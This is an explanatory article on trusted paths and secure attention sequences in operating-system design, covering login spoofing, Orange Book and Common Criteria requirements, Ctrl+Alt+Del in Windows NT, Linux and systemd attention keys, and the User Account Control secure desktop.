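# Trusted path and secure attention sequences in operating-system design

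## What a trusted path must guarantee

A trusted path is a channel between a user and the trusted part of a computer system that applications can neither imitate nor intercept. People need one when they type a password, approve an installation or change the secrecy level of a session, because a program that could fake the question or the answer would gain powers that nobody gave it. The simplest example of such an attack is login spoofing, in which a program shows a false login screen to collect a password. Many computer users have used a trusted path when pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del before a Windows login, as some systems require. This is a secure attention sequence (SAS), a key combination that always reaches the system and that no application can capture.

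### A false login prompt

An attacker logs in to a shared terminal under an ordinary account, starts a program that imitates the system's login prompt, and walks away. The next person types a name and password. The program records both, reports an incorrect password and exits, and the real login prompt appears. The victim assumes they mistyped, enters the password again and gets a session that looks normal.

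Unix users were discussing the trick openly by September 1990. In the Usenet thread *Finding Passwords*, Yarvin replied to someone who had described the whole sequence down to the "Sorry wrong password". The trick was not new even then, as the US Department of Defense (1985) had defined a trusted path five years earlier as a mechanism that untrusted software cannot imitate.

Yarvin believed login spoofing had a simple fix. SunOS, Sun Microsystems' version of Unix, put the machine's name before "login:" on the first attempt but showed only "login:" after a wrong password. When a spoofing program exits, a new login starts, so the victim sees the machine's name where only "login:" should appear. This helps only users who know the rule and watch for it, and they see the clue after the password has been stolen. A spoofing program could also defeat the scheme by copying the distinctive prompt.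 Greco (1990) posted a short script that did this in *Finding Passwords* and said it took "about 15 seconds" of thought.

In *Finding Passwords*, Sesow (1990) doubted that Unix could deter a dedicated imitator on a terminal at all, but made an exception for Telnet, a protocol for logging in over a network. The exception makes sense because a user who opens a new network connection starts the exchange, while a user who sits down at a terminal has to deal with whatever is already running on it.

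In *History of exploits*, Horsfall recalled another home-made defence, which was to type a wrong password first on purpose. A fake login program would usually take the wrong password and exit, so the right one would go to the real system. This worked only because the people who wrote the fakes were rarely clever enough to make them ask more than once or check the password. Horsfall's former boss had a more interesting idea, which was to let only root, the Unix administrator account, sound the terminal's bell, so that a prompt without a "ding" must be false. The system would then have a signal that no other account's programs could produce, whatever they printed. But users would have to notice when the bell was missing, and an attacker could still ring it by getting a program running as root to print text of the attacker's choosing.

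In April 2005, fifteen years after the Usenet thread, Gerhard's bug report *login is vulnerable to local pishing attacks* described the same flaw in Debian, a Linux distribution. The proposed fix would make the login prompt expire after 60 seconds, and the user would then have to press a special key combination to get a new one. Gerhard called it "quick 'n dirty" and put a question mark after "safe" when describing the key. The fix's roughness matters less than the change in approach, which has the user request a new prompt instead of inspecting the one on screen.

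A user cannot tell a genuine login prompt from a good copy by looking at it, because any program that can draw freely on the terminal or display can produce the same characters or pixels. The two differ only in which program drew them, and the screen does not show that. Adding a logo, a colour or a machine name to the genuine prompt does not help, because an imitator can copy those too.

Ordinary access controls do not stop a spoofing program either, because it exceeds no permission. It runs under its owner's account, on a terminal the owner was entitled to use, and reads the password that the victim types into it.

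### The parts of the system involved

Four terms recur in every design. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware directly and decides which other programs may use memory, files and devices. The window server, or compositor, combines the windows of all applications into one picture and sends each application its keystrokes and clicks. Synthetic input is keystrokes or clicks generated by software instead of a physical device. Screen readers and remote-control tools depend on it, but a hostile program can also use it to press "Allow" without the user. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system's security rules to hold.

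The kernel belongs to the TCB. On a graphical system, the window server usually has to belong to it as well, because a program that controls the whole display and routes every keystroke could forge a prompt or copy a password by itself. Each program added to the TCB brings more bugs that could break the security rules. For its higher security grades, the Department of Defense told designers to keep out of the TCB anything that wasn't essential to enforcing those rules.

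According to the Department's definition of the TCB, whether a TCB enforces its policy correctly depends on its internal mechanisms and on "correct input by system administrative personnel", for instance of a user's clearance. A trusted path is therefore more than a convenience for users, because it is how a person's instructions enter the machine. Even a flawless kernel with a verified design will carry out a forged instruction to raise someone's clearance.

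### The Orange Book: from login to any sensitive exchange

The Department of Defense published these definitions on 26 December 1985 in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (TCSEC), known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. Its agencies had to use the criteria when evaluating computers for classified and other sensitive information. The grades, from lowest to highest, are D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. The criteria don't require a trusted path at B1 or below, so a B1 system could check passwords, keep an audit log and label every file with its classification, yet still be vulnerable to a fake login prompt.

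The requirement first appears at B2. The TCB must support "a trusted communication path between itself and user for initial login and authentication", and communications via this path "shall be initiated exclusively by a user."

The word "exclusively" matters because, if only the user can open the path, the user needs just one habit, which is never to type a password at a prompt they did not request, whatever it looks like. Sesow's exception for Telnet and Gerhard's expiring prompt rest on the same principle.

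B2 requires a trusted path only for login, however. The TCB must also notify a terminal user immediately when the session's security level, which determines what information the session may read and write, changes, but B2 does not require this notice to use the trusted path. A B2 system could print the notice as ordinary text, and an application could print the same text when the level had not changed.

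At B3, the path must now serve whenever "a positive TCB-to-user connection is required", such as at login or for a change of security level. Either the user or the system may open it, and it must be "logically isolated and unmistakably distinguishable from other paths".

These changes are connected. The system must be able to initiate contact if it is to warn the user or ask a question, so a prompt that the user did not summon may now be genuine. The B2 habit therefore no longer protects users, and something else has to separate real prompts from false ones. B3 requires the path itself to be unmistakable, but it does not specify how a designer could achieve this when any program can draw anything.

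A1 keeps the B3 wording, but higher grades require stronger evidence that the mechanism works. Testers must find a B2 system "relatively resistant to penetration"; at B3 they may find no design flaws and only a few correctable implementation flaws. From B1 upward, they must also check that no unauthorised program can put the TCB into a state where it fails to respond to other users. This check is vital for a trusted path because a user who presses the reserved key and gets no response may give up and use whatever prompt is on the screen.

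### Common Criteria: a requirement with blanks to fill in

Common Criteria (2022), the Orange Book's international successor, is a catalogue of numbered components. Someone writing a security specification selects components and completes them for a type of product or a single product. The trusted path is component FTP_TRP.1. The TSF, the security functionality of the product under evaluation, takes the place of the Orange Book's TCB.

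ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, publish the same catalogue. The current edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2026), replaced the 2022 edition in May 2026 after a restructuring and a review of terminology, and it retains FTP_TRP.1. The component's wording is the same in the 2022 edition and in the draft of the new one (ISO/IEC, 2024), which adds a note on each choice. In March 2026 the Common Criteria users' forum described significant challenges in moving existing specifications even to the 2022 edition (CCUF, 2026), so products will carry the 2022 wording for some time yet.

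FTP_TRP.1 has three elements:

- The TSF must provide a communication path to local users, remote users or both. The path must be logically distinct from other paths, give "assured identification of its end points", and protect the data on it from modification, disclosure or other violations that the author names.
- The TSF must let the chosen parties open the path. The author picks from the TSF itself, local users and remote users.
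- The TSF must require the path for initial authentication, for other services that the author lists, or for both.

An author can come close to B2 by letting only users open the path and requiring it only for login, or close to B3 by widening both choices. As a result, two products can both conform to FTP_TRP.1 and give quite different protection. According to the introduction to this part of Common Criteria, untrusted applications can neither modify nor learn a user's responses, yet an author may complete the component with protection from modification alone. Anyone who reads "FTP_TRP.1" on a certificate therefore has to look up how the author filled in the blanks.

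The catalogue also lists events that a product should be able to log. The minimal level of auditing covers failures of the trusted path, and the next level covers every attempted use. Such a log helps in spotting a broken path, but it is nearly useless against spoofing because a false prompt never touches the real path and so leaves no entry. Another component, FTA_TAH.1, is more helpful against spoofing. After a successful login, it shows the user how many attempts have failed since the last success. If a user has just been told "wrong password" and the count is zero, the earlier prompt was false, and the user can at least change the password before someone else uses it.

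FTP_TRP.1 is easy to confuse with FTP_ITC.1, the component for a trusted channel, which links the TSF to another trusted IT product, for example to pass security data between two servers. Both components use almost the same wording to require a logically distinct link with assured end points and protection from modification and disclosure. They differ in that a trusted path has a person at the far end instead of a machine. Two machines can verify each other's identity cryptographically, and the catalogue has a further family of components for this, covering shared secrets, authentication of the peer and encryption of data in transit. A person cannot check a digital signature by eye, so any assurance must come through something the person sees, hears or does, such as pressing a key.

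So a trusted channel cannot stand in for a trusted path. When a remote user logs in over an encrypted connection, the encryption ends at a program on the user's own machine. Between that program and the person lie a screen and a keyboard, and login spoofing happens there. A remote trusted path is really a trusted channel with a local trusted path at the end of it, and the local stretch is the harder one to build. (An AI agent that sees only screenshots is awkward to place in this scheme, being neither a person at a keyboard nor a machine with a key.)

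### Two halves and five questions

A trusted path must provide assurance in both directions. The introduction in Common Criteria describes this as assurance that the user is communicating with the correct TSF and the TSF with the correct user. The ISO/IEC draft describes the corresponding harms. Without a trusted path, applications can intercept users' passwords and impersonate those users, after which nobody can reliably say who did what. Applications can also show false information to an unsuspecting user, who then acts on it.

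A trusted path must guarantee that anyone reading a message from the system can tell where it came from. For input, it must also guarantee that the system can identify who supplied a response and that no other program can read or alter that response.

A design can protect either half of the trusted path, input or output, without protecting the other. If the system draws a consent dialog that no application can copy but accepts synthetic clicks on its buttons, a hostile program can answer for the user. Login spoofing is a failure of the output half. Even if no other program can read or send keystrokes in the system's own password box, an application can draw a fake box and collect the password the user types there. Protecting the keyboard doesn't prevent this, because the application is receiving its own input in the ordinary way.

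Neither half of the guarantee covers whether the message is true. If a genuine system dialog repeats a name that an application chose for itself, the path has worked correctly but has given the application's claim the system's authority.

The two halves break down into five questions that anyone can put to a design:

1. **Who can start it?** If only the user can, an unbidden prompt is suspect. If the system can too, users need another way to tell. It is worth asking at the same time who can block it.
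2. **Who can draw on it?** This includes drawing over part of a genuine message, which can hide a warning while leaving the button visible.
3. **Who can read it?** A password that another program can log is lost even if the prompt was real.
4. **Who can answer it?** The system has to distinguish the person's response from one that software generated.
5. **How does the user know?** The answer should name something an imitator cannot reproduce, and something people will actually notice.

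Put to the standards themselves, the questions show where each requirement is specific and where it leaves the designer alone.

| Question | Orange Book, B2 | Orange Book, B3 | FTP_TRP.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it? | The user only | The user or the TCB | Whichever of the TSF, local users and remote users the author selects |
| Who can draw on it? | No rule beyond the glossary's ban on imitation | Isolation from other paths | Separation from other paths |
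| Who can read it? | No explicit rule | Covered only through isolation | Only the end points, if the author selects disclosure |
| Who can answer it? | No explicit rule | Covered only through isolation | The identified end point |
| How does the user know? | By having started it | The path is "unmistakably distinguishable" | "Assured identification", by no stated method |

The bottom row is the weakest. B3 and FTP_TRP.1 require that the user be able to tell the trusted path from other paths, but they don't provide a way to do so. B2 does, by having the user act first, so the user doesn't have to judge by appearances. This works only if the user's first action always reaches the system, whatever program has control of the keyboard.

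## Reserving a key sequence that only the system receives

Keystrokes normally go to whichever application has keyboard focus, so a program showing a false login box would also receive any ordinary key the user pressed to test it. A secure attention sequence needs lower-level code that receives keystrokes before applications do and withholds one combination from them. Windows NT, the basis of every current version of Windows, built its login around such a reserved combination. Unix and other systems implemented their own, which differ mainly in what they do to running programs when someone presses the keys.

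### From keypress to login box in Windows NT

Winlogon is the Windows program that manages logging in, locking the screen and logging out. Microsoft's *How Interactive Logon Works* describes its part in Windows versions from NT 4.0 to Server 2003, and Microsoft's reference for developers of login software fills in the start-up:

1. As the computer starts, Winlogon registers Ctrl+Alt+Del with the system. It does so before any other application can, so none can have claimed the combination first.
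2. Winlogon creates three desktops, which in Windows are separate screen surfaces with their own windows. One belongs to Winlogon, one holds the user's applications and one holds the screen saver. They share the same screen, keyboard and mouse, and only one is visible at a time.
3. While nobody is logged in, the Winlogon desktop shows a box asking for Ctrl+Alt+Del.
4. When the user presses the keys, the system notifies Winlogon, which switches to its own desktop if another is showing. It then displays the login box if nobody is logged in, the unlock box if the computer is locked, and otherwise a "Windows Security" box with options such as changing the password.
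5. A library inside Winlogon called the GINA draws the login box, collects the name and password and sends them to the Local Security Authority, the process that checks them.
6. If they are right, the GINA starts the user's session and Winlogon switches to the application desktop. If they are wrong, the Winlogon desktop stays in view with an error message.

A fake login box left running by another user appears on the application desktop. Pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del replaces that desktop with the Winlogon desktop, so the fake box receives neither the keypress nor the password typed next. Microsoft also calls the Winlogon desktop the secure desktop, because only trusted system processes can draw or receive input there.

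Pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del can also expose a fake login screen. On a real login screen, the keys should bring up a login box. If the "Windows Security" box appears instead, somebody is already logged in and the login screen was a program running in that person's session.

The GINA was a weak point because an organisation could replace it. In *Windows NT Security, Part 1*, Russinovich (1998) gave as examples a custom GINA that took a voice command instead of Ctrl+Alt+Del and one that identified users by retinal scan. Since the GINA ran with Winlogon's privileges and handled every password, any replacement became part of the TCB. Windows Vista removed the GINA but kept Winlogon and the key sequence.

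### Why Ctrl+Alt+Del

Windows NT used Ctrl+Alt+Del for logging in because the same keys restarted a PC running DOS. Larry Osterman, an engineer on the first version of NT, explained the choice in Microsoft's *Why is Control-Alt-Delete the secure attention sequence (SAS)?* (2005). Jim Kelly, NT's security architect, needed a combination that the system could take away from applications without breaking any of them. Applications already on sale used every other candidate, but none used Ctrl+Alt+Del, because users expected it to restart the computer. Osterman recalled pressing it at the first NT login box "with a fair amount of trepidation".

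The sequence is secure because the operating system traps it where nothing outside the TCB can handle it. One reader made this point in the comments, correcting another who thought the combination was secure because nobody else had used it. Ctrl+SysRq would have been just as safe. Kelly chose the combination for compatibility, and a designer with no old applications to protect could reserve almost any sequence.

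The keypress is only as trustworthy as the operating system that receives it. Osterman conceded in the same comments that a user who does not know what a computer is running has to reboot it to be sure it is running NT. An intruder who has replaced the whole system also controls the response to Ctrl+Alt+Del, and Osterman advised reformatting the disk in that case.

According to Russinovich, the US National Computer Security Center, which rated products against the Orange Book, gave NT 3.5 with Service Pack 3 a C2 rating in July 1995. C2 does not require a trusted path, but the evaluators found that Ctrl+Alt+Del met the B-level requirement for one. They also credited NT with a second B-level feature, separate accounts for administrative roles. NT still did not qualify for a B-level rating, which required, among other things, classification labels on files. The C2 rating applied only to a standalone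 machine with networking switched off, so it offers no assurance about remote logins.

### Systems that clear the terminal

On older systems with text terminals, the usual defense was to remove whatever program was on the terminal. PLATO, the University of Illinois's computer-teaching system, used Shift+Stop for this in the 1970s. The key combination took a user out of the current lesson, so pressing it before signing on would exit any lesson written to look like the sign-on page.

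On OpenVMS, Digital Equipment Corporation's operating system, an administrator can set a terminal to require users to press Break before logging in. When they do, the system disconnects any process logged in at the terminal before it offers a login prompt, which removes a password-stealing program along with the rest of its owner's session.

AIX, IBM's version of Unix, uses Ctrl+X followed by Ctrl+R, which also stops the processes using the terminal. Pressing the keys at a genuine login prompt brings up a new login prompt, while pressing them while someone is logged in opens the trusted shell, a restricted command line that runs only trusted programs. So if the trusted shell appears when a user presses the keys at what looks like a login prompt, the prompt was false, much as the "Windows Security" box reveals a false login screen on NT. The AIX key sequence works only on terminals where an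 administrator has enabled it.

The Linux kernel has an attention key, which Morton (2001), in *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling*, called "an undefeatable way of killing all programs which could be masquerading as login applications". On a PC keyboard, it kills every process that has the console open. The console is the text terminal that the kernel provides on the machine's own screen and keyboard. The key works even when a graphical program has taken over the keyboard, so it also kills the graphical display server. A system set to start with a graphical login then restarts the server, as intended.

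There are two ways to invoke it. Alt+SysRq+K works only if the kernel was built with a set of emergency keys, and Morton advised against using it. The recommended method is for the administrator to assign the function to a key combination of their choice at start-up. Morton suggested Ctrl+Alt+Pause. Only the administrator may change the assignment.

But harmless programs also hold the console open. Morton's examples were `gpm`, which provides a mouse pointer on text screens, and the task scheduler Vixie cron. One prominent distribution's start-up scripts left the console open in every background service they launched, so pressing the key before logging in would shut down all those services. Morton regarded these as bugs in the programs and told readers to complain to their distributor.

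Ten years later, the key could bring down the whole machine. A user of the Linux distribution openSUSE reported that pressing it on the first console killed systemd, the program that starts and supervises everything else on most Linux systems. Its predecessor, sysvinit, survived. The user called the bug "security relevant", believing that people ought to press the key before every console login. In reply, Slaby (2011) suspected that systemd was attached to the console, in which case the key was working as designed.

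Morton's page also reports a claim that the Linux key is not a "true SAK" as C2 systems require, and adds, "This author does not know why." The Linux kernel documentation still carries this note. The claim is wrong about C2, which requires no such key. But when systemd's developers replaced the Linux key, they gave a good reason not to call it a true SAK.

### A Linux key that switches instead of killing

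Linux desktops went for years without a usable equivalent of Ctrl+Alt+Del. Ubuntu's bug tracker contains a request for one, *Secure attention key*, intended to prevent login spoofing on unattended computers in schools and libraries. The tracker marks it "Won't Fix" for three login programs.

The key that systemd did add began as a remedy for frozen screens. GNOME's *Rescue key sequence to make the display manager start* describes a user whose display server has hung. The user cannot switch to another session because the display server itself has to respond to the switching keys. The request therefore proposes that logind, systemd's login service, listen to the keyboard independently. The logind manual, *org.freedesktop.login1*, still gives a deadlocked compositor as its example of when to press the key. Recovery from a hang and secure attention both require a key that works whether or not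 the program controlling the screen handles it.

LWN's *Systemd 257 released* (2024) reproduces the release notes of 10 December 2024 that introduced it. It works in three steps:

1. The login service watches the input devices for Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc at all times, whichever session is in the foreground.
2. When someone presses the combination, it sends a signal called SecureAttentionKey over D-Bus, the messaging system that Linux services use among themselves. The signal identifies the seat, meaning the set of screen and input devices, where it happened.
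3. The display manager, the program that runs the graphical login screen, receives the signal and switches the seat to that screen.

Lennart Poettering, systemd's lead developer, gave two reasons for not relying on the kernel key. First, he called it "a bit too drastic". Systemd's main process now opens the console only briefly to print status messages, but if someone presses the key at that moment, the process is killed and the system goes down. The second reason is security. The kernel key kills the processes that have the console open but does not take away their owner's right to open it, so an attacker with console access can immediately reopen it and show another false prompt. This weakens Morton's claim that the key is "undefeatable", and the note about a "true SAK" does not mention it.

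With the new key, the user's session keeps running but loses the keyboard, mouse and screen. Poettering said that unprivileged code gets no chance to interfere. *Ctrl+Alt+Del (three-finger salute) action*, a discussion among developers of the security-focused Linux distribution Kicksecure, casts doubt on this by noting that a program with write access to one of Linux's virtual terminals can make the display switch between terminals. A logged-in user's programs normally have this access. Malware in the hidden session could therefore bring itself back into view, perhaps with a copy of the login screen that the user has just summoned. The protection on Linux thus depends on which programs may switch the display back, whereas Winlogon avoids the problem by owning the desktops and deciding which one is visible.

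The signal also does nothing unless the display manager acts on it, and support is uneven:

- **GDM**, GNOME's display manager, has supported the key since the release candidate of version 47, according to the change log that Debian distributes. The Debian record of the source changes describes the behaviour as switching back to the login screen when the signal arrives.
- **SDDM**, long the usual choice for the KDE desktop, gained support by July 2024, according to bluescreenavenger (2023), in *kscreenlocker crash recovery advice doesn't make sense when there are no VTs*, a KDE bug report with later updates. That was after SDDM's version 0.21.0, so a distribution that ships the plain 0.21.0 release lacks it. Debian (2026) packages much newer snapshots of the code, the latest from August 2026, which should include it.
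- **LightDM**, which Linux Mint and several Ubuntu variants use, had only an unreviewed patch in July 2024. Its first release in four years came out in August 2026 under new maintainers. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported support for a newer graphics toolkit and a backlog of fixes, with no word of an attention key, so its users should not count on having one.
- **Plasma's own login manager**, which Edmundson (2025), in *A roadmap for a modern Plasma login manager*, proposed because SDDM's design was holding KDE back, needs the same check before anyone relies on the key there.

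If the display manager does not support the key sequence, pressing it changes nothing on the screen, and the user may conclude that the prompt is genuine even when it is false. The same happens if an administrator disables the sequence in the login service's configuration.

### Choices for a designer

| System | Keys | What happens to running programs | What the user should see |
|---|---|---|---|
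| PLATO | Shift+Stop | The current lesson ends | A page outside the lesson |
| OpenVMS | Break | The system disconnects the terminal's logged-in process | A new login prompt |
| AIX | Ctrl+X, Ctrl+R | The system stops processes using the terminal | A new login prompt, or the trusted shell if someone was logged in |
| Windows NT | Ctrl+Alt+Del | They continue on a hidden desktop | A login, unlock or "Windows Security" box |
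| Linux kernel | Set by the administrator | The kernel kills every process with the console open | A restarted login |
| systemd | Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc | They continue in a hidden session | The login screen, if the display manager supports the key |

Killing the processes using the terminal is the simplest policy to enforce, since a dead process cannot draw on the screen or read the keyboard. But it destroys unsaved work, which discourages people from pressing the key mid-session, and it fails if the attacker has another process ready to take over the terminal. Switching away from the processes preserves the user's work, so the key can also be used for locking the screen or changing a password, as well as for logging in. However, the hidden programs are still running, so the system must keep them from reading the keyboard or returning to the screen on their own.

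The Kicksecure developers considered freezing the user's programs as a compromise. They found that the system cannot freeze everything, because systemd's main process ignores the freeze signal and systemd may treat other services that stop responding as crashed and restart them. That leaves freezing only the programs of logged-in users, which requires the system to identify all of those programs correctly.

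The next choice is whether to put the code in the kernel or in a login service. A kernel can catch the key even when every other program has hung, and it needs no help from a display manager. But the Linux kernel can't identify the real login screen, so it can only clear the console and rely on the right program to restart. A login service tracks sessions and seats and can request a particular screen. However, this adds the service, the messaging system and the display manager to the TCB, and a fault in any of them stops the key from working. When one reader asked whether D-Bus was robust enough for the job, Poettering replied that a system whose D-Bus has failed has much bigger problems anyway. That is true of a crash, but if a display manager ignores the signal, there is no other symptom.

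A designer can also use a physical button instead of a key combination. Key combinations need no new hardware, but remote-control programs and virtual machines routinely generate keystrokes. A button wired directly to trusted hardware, such as the side button that confirms payments on Apple's phones, avoids this problem if no software can produce its signal.

Any design needs testing at the login screen, where users should press the key. SDDM failed there at first. The patch that added support, *Respond to SecureAttentionKey events from logind*, first had to fix a fault that appeared when a request for the login screen arrived while that screen was already showing. In one set-up the display hung, and on a fresh copy of Kubuntu 24.04 a second login screen started alongside the first. Users who pressed the key before each login would have triggered the fault regularly. Other useful tests are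 to press the key from a full-screen application, with the compositor frozen, and twice in quick succession.

### Where the protection lapses

An attacker can get around even a perfectly reserved key by not asking for it. The real NT login screen requires Ctrl+Alt+Del, while a fake one just shows boxes for a name and password. Users then have to notice that a step is missing, as they did with the terminal bell that Horsfall's boss reserved for genuine prompts. A reader commenting on Microsoft's account of the key doubted that users would notice, since in that reader's experience people type a password into anything that looks like a login prompt. Later experiments tested how people respond to fake prompts, but the objection doesn't depend on them, because the system can require the key only on its own login screen.

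Most Windows PCs no longer require users to press Ctrl+Alt+Del before logging in. Windows XP's Welcome screen let people log in without the keys, though pressing them twice brought up the older login box. In current versions, enabling the policy "Interactive logon: Do not require CTRL+ALT+DEL" removes the requirement. The policy is enabled by default on standalone PCs and, from Windows 8 onward, on PCs in an organisation's domain, unless the organisation changes it. Windows Server still requires the keys by default. Where they aren't required, a cautious user can still press them, because Winlogon responds under either setting, but nothing on the screen suggests doing so.

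Remote sessions make the path between the user and their own computer a problem again. When someone using Windows Remote Desktop presses Ctrl+Alt+Del, their own computer receives it. To reach the remote computer, they press Ctrl+Alt+End, which the Remote Desktop program translates into Ctrl+Alt+Del. But Windows does not reserve Ctrl+Alt+End locally, so a program imitating a full-screen remote session could receive it and display a fake login box. Pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del first at least confirms which local system is in control.

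Virtual machines have a similar gap. *Add Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc key command for logind's SecureAttentionKey* (n3rdopolis, 2025) added a menu item to virt-manager, a program for running virtual machines on Linux, that sends systemd's combination to the virtual machine. The menu item is needed because the host computer may take the real keypress for itself. With it, the system inside the virtual machine receives its attention key from software and has to trust whatever program controls its virtual keyboard.

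On a Windows tablet with suitable buttons but no keyboard, the user can press the Windows button and the power button together instead of Ctrl+Alt+Del. Authorised touch keyboards and remote-support tools can issue the sequence through a Windows function called SendSAS. The caller must be either a system service or an accessibility program with the UI Access flag, which exempts it from many of the limits on controlling other programs' windows. A separate policy determines which of these may use the function. Unless an administrator changes the policy, only accessibility programs running on the secure desktop can.

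SendSAS is of little use for stealing passwords, because a program that calls it only brings up the real secure desktop, where the program can neither draw nor read input. However, because a program can trigger the sequence, its arrival at Winlogon does not show that a person pressed the keys. A system that needs a person's consent therefore has to establish that consent separately, after the secure screen has appeared.

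## Taking over the screen for a consent prompt

Windows can also switch to the secure desktop when nobody has pressed Ctrl+Alt+Del. User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced in Windows Vista, does this by default when it asks whether a program may run with administrator rights. Any program can trigger a UAC prompt, so users cannot assume they started the exchange, and the prompt has to be safe to answer even when malware requested it.

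### Why an administrator's programs run with limited rights

Windows attaches an access token to every program it starts. The token identifies the user and lists the groups and privileges that determine what the program may do. According to Microsoft, before Vista an administrator received one token at login, which carried most administrative privileges. Any program the administrator opened, including one that arrived by email, could install software or reconfigure the system. Russinovich points out in *User Account Control* that running with standard rights instead protects the computer's security settings, including its antivirus program and firewall.

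According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, an administrator since Vista has received both a full administrator token and a second token that identifies the same user but lacks the administrative groups and privileges. Windows starts the desktop with the limited token, and programs launched from the desktop inherit it, so an administrator can browse the web and read email with a standard user's rights.

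When a program needs more privileges, an administrator normally sees a consent prompt with Yes and No buttons. A standard user sees a credential prompt, which asks for an administrator's name and password. Most home users saw the consent prompt, because the first account on a new Vista computer was an administrator, according to Microsoft's *Windows Vista Application Development Requirements for User Account Control Compatibility*.

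A click is weak evidence that the user chose to open a program, so Windows asked for confirmation, which many people found absurd. As Microsoft's *New UAC Technologies for Windows Vista* explains, the Windows desktop itself runs with standard rights, so any other program with standard rights can send it keystrokes. If opening a program from the desktop were enough to grant it administrator rights, malware could gain those rights by sending the keystrokes to open it.

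### From request to answer

1. Someone tries to start a program, and Windows checks whether it needs administrator rights. Most such programs declare this in a manifest, a file of settings that comes with the program. For some older programs without one, Windows looks for signs of an installer, such as "setup" in the file name.
2. If the program needs those rights, the ordinary launch fails with an error. Windows then passes the request to the Application Information service, which runs as part of the system.
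3. Windows examines the program's file to find its publisher. It distinguishes its own components, programs with a verified publisher's signature and programs without one, and colours the prompt accordingly.
4. Windows checks its settings to decide whether to ask and on which desktop.
5. By default, it switches to the secure desktop. The user sees a dimmed picture of their own desktop with the prompt in front.
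6. The user selects Yes or No, or enters a name and password. They cannot return to other work until they respond.
7. Windows switches back to the user's desktop. If the user approved, the service starts the program as a new process with an administrator token.

A program that is already running never gains rights this way, because the service always creates a new process. But any program that the new process starts inherits the new process's token, so a single Yes can cover several programs.

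The dimmed picture is there for the user's convenience. Microsoft considered using the plain blue-green background of Vista's login screen instead, but the prompt usually appears in the middle of a task, and the designers wanted users to see which window had led to it.

### Two attacks that the switch blocks

In early test versions of Vista, the consent prompt appeared on the ordinary desktop near the window that had caused it. Microsoft's May 2006 design post *User Account Control Prompts on the Secure Desktop* explained why this was unsafe.

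Malware could start its own installer, wait for the real prompt and paint a false one over it. The user would approve what appeared to be a request from Windows Update, and the approval would go to the malware. Windows could not prevent this on a shared desktop because its graphics system let a program with few rights paint over the window of a program with many.

The other attack used a false mouse pointer. Windows lets programs change the pointer's appearance, so malware could hide the real one and draw another some distance away. A user who recognised the malware from the prompt might move the visible pointer to the button that refuses the request, but the real pointer would be over "Allow", so clicking would approve it.

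A false prompt painted over the real one breaks the output half of the trusted path, because the user reads text that did not come from the system. A false pointer breaks the input half, because the system receives an answer the user did not mean to give. Both attacks require access to the desktop that displays the real prompt, so moving the prompt to the secure desktop, where only trusted system processes run, prevents them.

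### A false Yes and a false password box

One reader of the design post asked what would stop a program from taking a screenshot, dimming it, filling the screen with it and drawing a false prompt on top. Another replied that nothing would, on any operating system, except perhaps requiring the user to press Ctrl+Alt+Del. Jim agreed on 15 May 2006 that the experience was "still spoofable", but added that malware does not gain administrator rights by imitating the prompt.

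When a user clicks Yes on a fake consent prompt, the malware that displayed it receives only the click. The Application Information service receives no answer, so it starts nothing. If the malware then makes a real request, Windows displays a real prompt, which the user must also approve.

A false credential prompt is different because a password remains useful after the user types it. Malware can store it, send it elsewhere or try it on other accounts. Microsoft's documentation says that an imitation "might be able to gather the credentials", but that the malware still does not gain elevated rights and that unspecified "other protections" limit what it can do with the password.

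Readers disputed that point in 2006. One believed that a stolen password would give malware only a standard user's rights, because UAC would prompt again at the next administrative task. Another replied that a program that knows an administrator's password can start a second program with full rights and no prompt. The second reader was right at least about the built-in Administrator account, whose programs UAC does not restrict by default. For other accounts, the password may still let an intruder log in later.

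Microsoft's *User Account Control*, the reference page for the secure-desktop setting, lists users giving their passwords to spoofed prompts as a vulnerability and the secure desktop as the countermeasure. This is too optimistic, because the secure desktop prevents tampering with a genuine prompt, but malware that imitates the whole screen does not interact with it.

Windows has a setting to counter false credential prompts, "Require trusted path for credential entry", which an administrator has to turn on. Windows then asks the user to press Ctrl+Alt+Del before it displays the name and password boxes on the secure desktop. If a false prompt also asks for Ctrl+Alt+Del, pressing the keys exposes it, as it would a false login screen.

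As at login, malware can leave out the step, and the user may not notice. The setting also adds a step to every genuine credential prompt, and it doesn't help with consent prompts, where there is no password to protect.

### Genuine prompts that mislead

Even a genuine prompt can lead users to the wrong decision. Microsoft designed the prompt to show information from the publisher's certificate if there is one, and otherwise the file's name and location. The program asking for rights cannot write the text. But whoever made an unsigned program chose its file name, so the prompt may mislead users even when it shows that name accurately.

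Users may also misjudge which program triggered a prompt. One reader of the design post imagined someone working in a large window when a small or invisible program requests administrator rights. The user would assume the request came from the large window and approve it. Jim's advice was to treat a prompt with no parent window as a warning sign, but another reader objected that the user would believe there was a parent window. Vista reduced the problem by placing requests from background programs on the taskbar instead of interrupting the user immediately.

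The prompt also does not describe what the program will do. James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, notes that the program named in the prompt may not match the operation about to take place. A user who approves a familiar tool may be approving whatever another program has arranged for that tool to do.

### Settings and their costs

An organisation can choose whether administrators must give consent or type credentials, and whether the prompt uses the secure desktop. Malware running on the user's desktop has different opportunities under each combination:

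| | Consent | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Secure desktop on | An imitation gains nothing | An imitation can collect a password |
| Secure desktop off | Malware can disguise the real prompt or mislead the user about the pointer | Malware can do the same, and an imitation can collect a password |

Asking administrators for a password, rather than just a click on Yes, protects a computer left unlocked, because a passer-by doesn't know the password. But it also gets administrators used to typing their password whenever the screen dims, which makes it easier for a fake prompt to steal it. Asking only for consent is better where malware is the main worry, while asking for a password is better where other people can reach the keyboard. An organisation that requires passwords has good reason to require Ctrl+Alt+Del as well.

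For standard users, the system can either show a credential prompt or refuse the request automatically. If it always refuses, these users never have a reason to enter an administrator's password, so any prompt that asks for one must be fake. But someone else then has to install their software. One administrator complained in a comment on the design post that the only options seemed to be giving users the password or visiting every computer in person.

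Switching to the secure desktop interrupts the user and, in test versions of Vista, could blank the screen. One reader reported waiting about five seconds. Microsoft blamed some graphics drivers and said it was working on them. Users still cannot paste from the clipboard on the secure desktop, so anyone who keeps a long password in a password manager has to type it out.

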